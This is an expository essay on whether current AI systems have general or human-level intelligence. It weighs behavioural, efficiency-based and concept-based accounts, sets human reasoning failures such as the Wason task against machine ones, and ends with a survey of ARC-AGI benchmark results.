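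They sort the evidence into three levels. The first, which they name after Turing's test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judge that the leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that this is already more evidence than we ask of each other.

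The final step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains what we observe. When a new colleague spots a mistake in a lease, calms an angry customer and sees why a joke fell flat, we conclude that she is intelligent without scanning her brain. Her intelligence explains all three things, and a lucky guess or a memorised script does not. Chen and colleagues want machines to be judged the same way. No single test would be decisive, but evidence would accumulate across tests.

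Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, finds the definition circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as the ones that take intelligence. He also finds it too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can prove that his fool's gold is gold, and a definition by performance similarly lets in anything that merely simulates intelligence. The charge of circularity is not very damaging, because people identified gold by comparing it with agreed samples long before anyone could state what it was made of. The clear cases of the person and the calculator are meant to supply such samples for intelligence. But samples are useful only when someone can say in what respect a new item must resemble them, and the critics dispute whether resemblance in behaviour is enough.

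### Why so many researchers disagree

Scaling, in AI research, means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. AAAI (2025), a scholarly society for AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field that drew on a survey. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* gives the number of respondents as 475, about two thirds of them from universities and a fifth from companies. Less than a year later, Chen and colleagues argued that systems of this kind already qualified as AGI, and they tried to explain the gap between their view and the survey result.

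Part of Chen and colleagues' explanation is that people confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. This is plausible, because a researcher who takes "AGI" to mean a machine that outperforms every expert could answer "unlikely" and still agree with them about every test result so far.

They also blame commercial interests, which tie the term to profit and reliability. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and that a revision in October 2025 required a panel of experts to verify any such declaration. Because commercial rights can depend on the term, the way businesses use it is a poor guide to psychology.

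Finally, they suggest that the conclusion is frightening and wounds human pride. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the doubters are wrong, and enthusiasts have motives too. The survey is also limited as evidence, because respondents were predicting what a method would achieve, and opinions from early 2025 cannot show how later models perform.

### Arguments and burden-shifting

Chen and colleagues answer a long list of objections. Some replies give a reason to think the objection is false. Others are mainly complaints that critics hold machines to a stricter standard than people. These complaints give the critic more to prove, but they do not show that the machines have what the critic says they lack.

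They answer the stochastic-parrot objection by arguing that models that succeed on truly new problems are doing more than parroting. The strength of this argument depends on how new the problems were.

Some critics make the point by distinguishing interpolation (filling in between known cases) from extrapolation (going beyond them). In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one commenter grants that a model could write a Beatles song in the style of Webern, because that lies between two styles it has seen, but doubts that it could write "Eleanor Rigby". Another replies that the distinction is clear only in simple cases. If someone has measured a liquid at 10 and 20 degrees, 15 is in between and 30 is outside. But a text has to be described by thousands of numbers, and nearly every new text falls outside the known examples in some direction.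 By that measure models extrapolate all the time, so the critics need a better way to say what models can't do.

Some critics object that language models lack an internal representation of their surroundings. Chen and colleagues, as quoted by Daily Nous, reply that a world model requires only "the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". This reply is weaker than it looks because it replaces a claim about what is inside the system with one about what the system can answer, and a critic who meant something internal has no reason to accept that change. Ali Hasan, commenting on the same page, notes that it also ignores Searle's Chinese room. Looking inside a model could test whether it has such a representation, and the result would be more convincing than a definition.

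Another objection is that models understand only words. Training on images has weakened it, but other versions are harder to answer. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, says that when models decide legal cases, they reason more like law students than like judges. They have learned from written opinions, which often leave out the real grounds of a decision. Another commenter cites an economist's test in which models drew a decent possum but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing at a foot. Someone else in the thread attributes this to the way developers added vision to finished language models, and expects the problem to disappear in one to three years. These claims are about performance, so better tests can settle them without any theory of meaning.

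In reply to the objection that intelligence requires a body, Chen and colleagues say that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The alien is a counterexample to the view that intelligence requires limbs, but Hawking is a bad one, because he had a body, had learned about the world through it from birth, and went on making plans of his own. Will Conner, another Daily Nous commenter, points out that the serious version of the objection is that general intelligence involves receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it. The remark that critics use the requirement only against AI doesn't answer this version, and it isn't obviously true.

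Daniel Story also argues that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent. They define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to include tasks that need a body. They could reply that their definition requires only "almost all cognitive tasks", but they would then have to say which human abilities are optional and why.

Their example for agency is the oracle at Delphi, which answers correctly when asked and never starts anything. They concede that current models do not form independent goals, but hold that intelligence does not require them. The example shows that we can imagine knowledge without initiative, though whether it answers a critic depends on what the critic means by general intelligence. If general intelligence means forming new goals when circumstances change, which Conner thinks plausible, the oracle lacks it, and using it as an example of intelligence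 assumes what they set out to prove.

Two further replies appeal to how we treat people. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people also have false memories and biases. This is a fair answer to anyone who says a single invented reference rules out intelligence. It doesn't answer a more careful complaint from a reader at Daily Nous, that a professor can usually tell you roughly where her knowledge is weak, whereas a model's errors are hard to predict. Chen and colleagues also defend models against the charge of learning too slowly, arguing that a chess master who needed ten years to learn plays as well as one who needed one. This is true of chess skill, but someone like Chollet, who considers efficient learning central to intelligence, would say that the quicker learner has shown more intelligence.

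### Aliens and other materials

Several of these replies rest on the idea that intelligence does not depend on what a thing is made of. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what causes them and what they cause. Turing had already made a modest case that the material is unimportant. He pointed out that Charles Babbage planned a computer in the 1830s that would have run on wheels and cards, so it can't matter much that brains and modern computers both use electricity.

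Block takes the idea further by imagining Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. We trade with them, publish in their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists then find that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. Perhaps one species draws inferences directly from sentences in its own language, while the other first translates them into an inner code that makes their logic explicit. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians aren't intelligent.

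Few critics of AI would deny that intelligence can look different from ours. Feser accepts this but asks where the variation stops, since someone could defend the intelligence of a stone by saying that it need not share our cognitive architecture. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics who commented at Daily Nous, would readily credit even a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, whereas a large team of engineers built the language models. He thinks a thing's history is part of the evidence about it.

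### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's thesis, which he calls psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He tells the story of the Martians to make clear that many kinds of processing would do, but he thinks some would not, however good the behaviour.

He strengthens the opposing view before attacking it. He drops the fallible judge and supposes that we can say, without circularity, what makes a reply sensible. Intelligence in conversation then becomes the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks nobody makes. Because it is defined as a capacity, a person who is paralysed, or who has reasons to act stupid, can still count as intelligent.

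The counterexample is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length, all written down in advance by its programmers. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on to the end. It can discuss grief or cricket as well as its programmers could, but it only matches strings and copies lines. Most people who consider the case conclude that the intelligence was the programmers', not the machine's.

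How long would the list be? Suppose each of the judge's remarks is ten words long, and that at each word there are on average ten reasonable ways to go on. That is a low estimate for English, and it gives *m* = 10¹⁰ possible remarks. Even a stripped-down machine, with only one stored reply for each course the conversation might take, needs a separate entry for every sequence of remarks, because a good reply depends on what came before. For a conversation in which the judge speaks *n* times, the number of entries is

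*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ⁿ,

which is very nearly *m*ⁿ, since the last term dwarfs the others. Three remarks already require 10³⁰ entries. Eight remarks make only eighty words, which would fit comfortably into Turing's five minutes, and they require 10⁸⁰, roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The ninth remark multiplies that by ten billion.

Maudlin regards the size as irrelevant, and he is right where the definition is concerned. If an unintelligent machine could behave perfectly in a universe large enough to hold it, then behaving intelligently is not the same as being intelligent. Anyone who wants to keep the definition has to call the list intelligent, which few people are willing to do.

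The size of Block's table does matter if behaviour is only supposed to be evidence of intelligence. A real machine that gives good answers can't be using such a table, because the table would be too large to build. For a network with a trillion weights, there would be about 10⁶⁸ of these eighty-word conversations per weight. If the network does well on conversations picked freely from that range, it must be exploiting something that many of them share. A calculation in Turing's paper shows how much a compact mechanism can gain this way. A hundred sheets of paper, each with room for 1,500 digits, can be filled in 10 to the power of 150,000 ways. A clerk with a short book of rules could work on any of them, though no table could list them all.

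This doesn't yet show that the conversations share anything deep. ELIZA also had an answer for every remark, and it needed only two hundred lines of code because it exploited common words such as "father". Its answers soon stopped making sense when someone deliberately tested it. The evidence must therefore include both a small mechanism and sensible answers to hostile questions on unfamiliar matters. When a system provides both, fewer shallow explanations of its behaviour remain.

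Maudlin thinks language models have proved that an unintelligent system with generally good output need not be larger than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent. His other argument is better, and close to the mimicry argument. If a shopper knew that some of the fruit on the shelves might be imitation, a quick look would no longer be enough to tell her that an apple had grown on a tree. He concludes that we cannot infer intelligence from the output of present-day computers. I do not think that follows, because the shopper can still cut the apple open or plant the seeds. She has learned that she needs tests that imitation fruit would fail. For a machine, these would be tests it could not pass using memorised answers, shortcuts or hidden human help.

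Feser rejects the whole procedure. He says nobody weighs hypotheses about whether the stage magicians Penn and Teller do real magic, because we know that their methods can only simulate it, and he thinks the same is true of computers and intelligence. The comparison is flawed because a program that finds an error in a contract has actually found it, while a magician only appears to saw an assistant in half. Following Searle, Feser discounts such results because he thinks computers respond only to the shapes of symbols and never to their meaning. A reader of his blog asked whether there was any task that a computer could never do. Feser's post implies that there need not be, since he allows that more data and better algorithms could make the simulation ever more convincing. The evidence therefore can't refute his view, but the machines' mistakes can't support it either.

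### One level or many abilities

Other critics would accept behaviour as the test but doubt that the question has a single answer. *Turing cycles*, a blog post from February 2026, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities". It answers the question in the *Nature* headline with yes in one sense and no in another. The post also objects to the slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind science-fiction robots.

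Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI advances along a single scale from below human intelligence to above it. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, in patterns unlike any seen in people.

This is a problem for any overall verdict. Suppose a person scores 0.9 on practical tasks and 0.3 on mathematics, and a machine scores the reverse. If mathematics counts for a share *w* of the total, the person's overall score is 0.9 − 0.6*w* and the machine's is 0.3 + 0.6*w*. The person's score is higher if *w* is less than a half, and the machine's is higher if it is more. We can't work out from the scores what *w* should be. Kenny Easwaran, also commenting at Daily Nous, makes this objection to Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which averages success over all problems using one particular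 weighting. Without a correct weighting, he thinks, we can still say that people are more general than thermostats, but perhaps not whether they are more or less general than some animals or than Wikipedia.

Chen and colleagues can accept much of this. They claim only that machines have *enough* breadth and depth, not more than we do, and testing against a threshold requires less precision than ranking. But it still requires a list of the abilities that count, and the choice of list can favour one side. A commenter at Leiter Reports accuses them of applying a low standard where it suits them. The commenter objects that they excuse models from matching both the best number theorist and the best physicist because no one person does, even though the models have memory, data and energy that no person has.

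A related worry is that Olympiad problems and doctoral exams are short, self-contained and written down, which are the conditions under which language models do best. An ordinary person, who is supposed to set the standard, would fail most of these tests, but she can run a household, notice that a friend is upset and return on Thursday to a job she left half done on Monday. Another commenter observed in early 2026 that models' real weaknesses seldom showed up in exams with one question and one answer, and gave the example of models losing track of what they were doing in work that went on for hours. That limit may change with each release, but a fair test has to include such work. A single system also has to show the full breadth of ability, so it is not enough for one model to pass for human in conversation and another to win an Olympiad medal.

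The commenter who complained about the low bar proposed giving people and machines the same energy and space when comparing them. He wrote that doing otherwise is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

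## The view that intelligence is efficient abstraction and adaptation

A third view still judges intelligence by behaviour but discounts whatever prior knowledge and practice can explain. On this view, a student who works out how to solve an unfamiliar kind of equation from one example shows more intelligence than a student who remembers the solution from last week's homework. Someone who holds this view can be impressed by a language model's answers and still want to know how much training went into them.

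### Chollet's definition

François Chollet set out the best-known version of this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs tests based on Chollet's work, says skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can raise it with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge.

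Chollet makes the definition exact with algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Here the thing is a solution good enough to reach a chosen level of skill at a task, and three quantities are shares of its length. Generalisation difficulty, *GD*, is the share still missing from the simplest strategy that works perfectly on the practice cases. It is zero when practice covers everything in the test. Priors, *P*, are the share that the system already contains at the start. Experience, *E*, is the useful information that practice supplies along the way, and it can exceed 1, because a system that fails to retain something needs it again. For one task and one course of practice, the score is

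*GD* / (*P* + *E*).

The full formula combines these scores across tasks:

*I* = average over tasks of [ *w* · *θ* · Σ *p* · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ].

Here *θ* is the required level of skill and *w* is the importance the tester gives the task. The sum runs over the courses of practice that would bring the system to that level, each with its probability *p*.

Suppose Ana and Ben learn a card game to the same standard, and a full strategy takes 100 bits (yes-or-no pieces of information) to write down. Both know similar games, which supply 40 of the bits, so *P* is 0.4. The simplest strategy that wins all the practice hands leaves out 50 bits, so *GD* is 0.5. Ana also notices hints in those hands that the simplest strategy ignores, and she learns the other 60 bits in one run through them, so her *E* is 0.6. Ben forgets everything from his first three runs and needs a fourth, so his *E* is 4 × 0.6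 = 2.4. Although they play equally well, Ana scores 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5, and Ben scores 0.5 / (0.4 + 2.4), or about 0.18.

The formula does not fully exclude skill that somebody else supplied. A program with the whole strategy built in has *P* = 1 and *E* = 0, so it scores 0.5, the same as Ana. ARC Prize's reading of the definition closes this gap by requiring a system to adapt to problems that its developers did not anticipate and so could not have solved in advance.

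Nobody can calculate the score for a real learner either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. Nor does anyone know how many bits of prior knowledge a person brings to a card game. Test designers instead try to hold priors and experience roughly equal, for instance by using unfamiliar puzzles that require only knowledge people acquire very early in life. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of such puzzles.

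In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker raises a more basic doubt about whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, while accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. An experienced judge may be slow to learn new software and still be better than her colleagues at identifying the issue that decides a case, and most people would call that intelligence too. Chollet's definition is a good account of fluid intelligence, but it leaves out much of crystallised intelligence.

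### Concepts as mental models

The definition also does not specify what an efficient learner does. According to Science News, Melanie Mitchell's answer is that people have concepts, or mental models of categories, situations and events. Concepts let people infer causes and predict the results of different actions, even in unfamiliar circumstances, to which people apply the concepts by analogy.

Mitchell and Martha Lewis studied this with letter strings. They asked, for example, what ijkl should change to if abcd changes to abce. Nearly everyone says ijkm, and so did the language models they tested. They then changed the order of the alphabet, for example by swapping b and u. In that alphabet b follows t, so qrst should change to qrsb. Getting this right requires applying the idea of "the next letter in the order" to the new alphabet, rather than remembering that u follows t. People still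 did well, but the GPT models of the time did worse.

*Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022), which Mitchell co-wrote, argues that understanding a concept requires the ability to use it in varied contexts. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a system has the concept. The paper proposes tests that present one concept in many forms. Testers need this variety because they tend to assume that a system that recognises one instance of a concept will recognise others, as a person would.

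In June 2026 Mitchell argued in The Yale Review that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in current AI systems, whose abilities are uneven. She connects this difference to how people learn. They are curious and constantly intervene in the world, while a language model passively predicts the next token. This description of language models fits their pretraining better than their later training on solving problems.

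Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026) presented Mitchell's view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. At a scientific meeting that Science News covered, Mitchell said that the core of understanding is doing the right thing reliably in a new situation. An alien mechanism could in principle meet that standard, so her view is compatible with machines understanding things. Her strongest evidence that current systems fall short is their uneven behaviour, and better behaviour would weaken that evidence whether or not the mechanism became more human.

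### Causal models and a video game

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, offer a related account of why people learn so quickly. They distinguish pattern recognition, which means finding features associated with a label or reward, from model-building, which means working out what causes what. A causal model lets people explain what they see, imagine what could have happened instead and plan what to do. They see human thought as fundamentally model-building, supported by pattern recognition.

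Their main example is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. The Deep Q-Network, a neural network that learned from the screen pixels and the score, trained on about 924 hours of play, while a professional gamer practised for about two hours. The network reached less than 10 per cent of the gamer's level. Later versions reached 83 and 96 per cent, but one was still below 3.5 per cent after two hours of play, hardly better than pressing buttons at random. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the gamer's average score within 20 minutes of practice.

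People who know the game can also pursue a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by just a little so as not to embarrass him. The network would have needed retraining for each goal, and Lake and colleagues expected that merely changing the colours of the objects would ruin its play.

A reviewer objected that the person and the network were doing different tasks. The person had spent years among objects and animals, and probably had experience of some of the games, while the network started from scratch. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this prior knowledge is why people succeed, so a machine that learns like a person needs something similar.

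That is a good answer to an engineer, but it makes the comparison a less clear measure of intelligence. In Chollet's formula, the gamer's knowledge of falling, swimming and bears counts toward *P* and lowers the score. Nobody knows how much of the gamer's advantage came from learning faster and how much from knowing more at the start. Prior knowledge also counts against a language model that picks up a word game from three examples, because its training text already included an enormous number of games and rules. The Deep Q-Network's failures are now a decade old and are not evidence about current systems.

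### Systematic thought

A child who learns the word "skip" can soon follow the instruction to skip backwards, or to skip twice around a cone, without having heard those phrases before. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this kind of ability to argue against neural networks. They observed that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions, and that the mind works on thoughts according to their structure, so anyone who can think one can think the other. They argued that a neural network could just as easily have one ability without the other, so it does not explain why people have both. A network designed to manipulate structured thoughts would, in their view, only implement the kind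 of mind they had described.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, answered with an experiment on people and a network. They analysed the responses of 25 people who learned an invented language for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Other words were operations. "Fep" repeated the previous circle three times, so "dax fep" meant red, red, red. "Kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. People studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then carried out ten new instructions. They produced exactly the right row 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Random guessing would have been right 2.8 per cent of the time for two circles, and far less often for longer rows.

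The network was an ordinary Transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it by meta-learning, which means training a system on many small tasks so that it becomes better at learning from examples. Each of the 100,000 tasks had its own randomly generated language, and none used the language from the human experiment. The weights were frozen during the test, so the network could learn the new words only from the examples in its input. The most systematic network from ten training runs was right 82.4 per cent of the time when its answers were sampled according to their probabilities, and 100 per cent of the time when it always gave its most probable answer.

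The network also made mistakes like people's, such as treating an operation as the name of a colour. The resemblance is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into its training at about the rate people made them.

On a standard test of instructions such as "jump around right twice", a Transformer without meta-learning had an error rate of 99.27 per cent after seeing "jump" used only on its own. With meta-learning, the error rate was 0.22 per cent. But the same method failed every time when the test required longer sequences than those in training, and it also failed on new and more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that a network can cope with new items if the task as a whole resembles those it trained on, but that meta-learning alone is not enough for unfamiliar kinds of task. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports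 that, after meta-learning, a network similarly handled combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

These results refute the claim that neural networks cannot behave systematically. They are a weaker answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation, because the systematic behaviour came from the training, and the same architecture did not show it when trained differently. However, people may also depend on training. Lake and Baroni point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine operations, and that people need years of schooling to reason systematically in mathematics and logic. If people become systematic through practice, a network's reliance on practice is not a defect.

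### Evidence that people reason abstractly

Mitchell and Lake treat people as the standard that machines fail to reach, so it matters whether the first premise of the argument against machine intelligence is true of people. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* calls the ability to acquire and use abstract knowledge a key component of human intelligence. Three kinds of evidence support this claim, but none is conclusive.

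Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, argues that babies have core knowledge, a few early systems for representing things such as objects, number, space and other agents. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up and hid a box. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the space where the box stood than when it stopped, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to be there and to be solid. In 2000 Fei Xu and Spelke found that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12, even though the experimenters varied the dots so that the babies could not rely on size or spacing. This is a simple kind of abstraction, because the displays had little in common except their number. Core knowledge also gives people a head start, so on Chollet's measure it makes them better prepared rather than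 more intelligent.

The second kind of evidence is learning from a single example. Lake and colleagues describe how people who see one character from an unfamiliar alphabet can recognise other versions of it, break it into strokes and draw new ones. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* discusses experiments in which people saw one object and drew others of the same category. Their drawings varied widely but had striking features in common. This looks like the use of a concept, but the paper also considers the simpler explanation that the visual system may already have learned such useful features that a quick adjustment is enough to separate the new category from others. That explanation fits recognition better than drawing, which requires some idea of how the parts go together.

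The third is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, accounted for it. A shared ability to reason abstractly would explain the pattern, and tests of unfamiliar visual puzzles are among the best indicators of *g*. But Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern can arise without a general ability. If the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them, two tests will share about 25, and their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5.

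People can also have an ability without depending on it. They can reason abstractly, but most of an ordinary day consists of things they have done before. The premise is most plausible for the unfamiliar part of the day, such as when the bus route has changed or the shop doesn't have an ingredient for a recipe.

### Where people fail

The selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, is a well-known problem for the idea that people reason with abstract rules. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About one person in ten gets this right. Many choose E and 4, but nothing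 on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version about drinking. The cards stood for people and showed "drinking a beer", "drinking a Coke", "22 years of age" and "16 years of age". The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none solved the abstract version. Both versions have the same logic, so the subject matter should make little difference if people solved such problems by applying an abstract rule about "if".

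Familiarity is not the whole explanation. Leda Cosmides found in 1989 that people also do well with invented rules about who may have a benefit, such as a rule that only men with a tattoo may eat cassava root. People may have a special talent for catching cheats, or rules about permission may make it clearer what to look for. Either way, people do better with some subjects than with others for reasons other than the logic of the problem.

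Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak found a similar weakness in analogy, the process Mitchell puts at the centre of human thought. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) they used a problem about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue it passes through, so the solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided. Some participants first read about a general who couldn't send his whole army down one mined road, so he divided it into small groups that converged on a fortress. Across these studies, only about three in ten then solved the medical problem without a hint. About three quarters solved it when the experimenters mentioned that the story might help.

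Most people could use the analogy when prompted, but few noticed it on their own. Gick and Holyoak found in 1983 that people were more likely to see the connection if they had first compared two stories of the same kind, presumably because the comparison drew attention to what the stories shared. People can abstract, but they often need a prompt or several examples to do so.

Defenders of human reason can appeal to the distinction between performance and competence. In Wason's card task, people may think they are being asked which cards would be most informative, and looking for positive cases is a sensible way to check a rule in many real situations. This defense is fair, but it also applies to machines. Solving a problem in one wording and failing in another doesn't by itself distinguish a language model from people. Critics need to show that the model fails more often than people do, or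 that it fails after changes that people hardly notice.

### Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to general intelligence as a standard. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports an interview in which he called humans' apparent generality "simply an illusion". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in Paris in which he gave this as his reason for avoiding the term AGI.

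Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that people define generality by what people can do and then cite themselves as the best example. Evolution fitted us for survival in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, though chess is much easier than walking for computers. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly compared with programs that are not especially difficult to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people adapt very well within the range of tasks they evolved for, but badly outside it.

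Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that no finite system can be good at everything, but argued that the brain could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and aeroplanes. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

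Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, so they can master only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs has to cover 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 such rules. Almost all of them have no pattern, so mastering one would mean memorising about a million separate answers, which nobody could do.

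But no learner could do better by generalising, because a patternless rule offers nothing to generalise from. The calculation proves that people are not universal learners, which Hassabis had already granted. It is not evidence against the more modest claim that people are competent at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, in a world that has patterns.

The chess example measures skill, which Chollet considers the wrong thing to measure. A chess program that beats Carlsen may be unable to learn draughts. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise Chollet for keeping the word "general", but they accept much of his argument and would also judge a system by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in 2026 LeCun cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know,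 it's what you do when you don't know." LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence but holds something very close to the third view.

The objection does affect how to compare people with machines. Human adaptation is uneven, since children learn to walk without lessons but need years of teaching to read well and do algebra. Evolution gives people an advantage on a test of adaptation that uses only moving objects, simple shapes and goals that a person would guess at once. A test built around long strings of digits would put them at a disadvantage. Any ranking by efficiency therefore depends on the choice of tasks, which Chollet's formula makes explicit through its scope and weights.

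## How well current systems reason abstractly

Chollet's first collection of ARC puzzles is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its successors. For years AI systems failed most of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but the best systems now solve nearly all of them. Anyone who says that machines can't reason abstractly has to explain how these systems solve the puzzles without abstract reasoning.

### One puzzle and four answers

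Each puzzle starts with a few worked examples, which are pairs of grids made of coloured cells. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

In one easy puzzle, each starting grid contains several coloured objects, and the finished grid is missing two of them. A person who solved it wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Someone who understands this rule can apply it to four objects or nine, whatever their colours and shapes.

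Language models usually get the puzzle as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are only labels, so it doesn't matter that 7 is larger than 3. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the puzzle in this form and asked each for its rule as well as its grid. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same rule as the person. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by their colour's digit, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples by coincidence, but it produced the wrong answer on the new grid. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit the examples.

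### The record on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first programs to make progress on grid puzzles did not use language models. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) describes the winner of a 2020 competition, which searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations until it found one that fitted the examples. It solved 21 per cent of the hidden puzzles. The best entry in a 2024 competition, which was built on a language model, reached about 54 per cent.

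At the end of 2024 an early version of o3 did much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that it scored 75.7 per cent within the foundation's usual spending limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained the model on the public practice puzzles, so the format was not new to it, but ARC Prize tested it on unpublished puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released to customers a few months later was a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, it solved 53 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort, and no more than 3 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025.

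ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI systems for about a year. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, reports 68.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 72.9 per cent for a combination of several models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), from July, reports that the model scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

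Some of these scores are more trustworthy than others. ARC Prize itself runs the tests on its "semi-private" puzzles, which it keeps unpublished but has to send to AI companies' servers during testing. The scores for o3 and Claude Opus 5 come from these tests. Anyone can report a score on the public puzzles, and ARC Prize warns on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* that it can't confirm those scores are authentic.

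Human scores depend a good deal on who takes the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, gives the scores of just two people on private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, 97 and 98 per cent. In a larger study that Beger and colleagues cite, the average was 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation made sure that at least two untrained people had solved each puzzle, which shows that the puzzles require no special training but not that any one person could solve them all. So on ARC-AGI-1, the best models are about level with the strongest people and well ahead of the average person.

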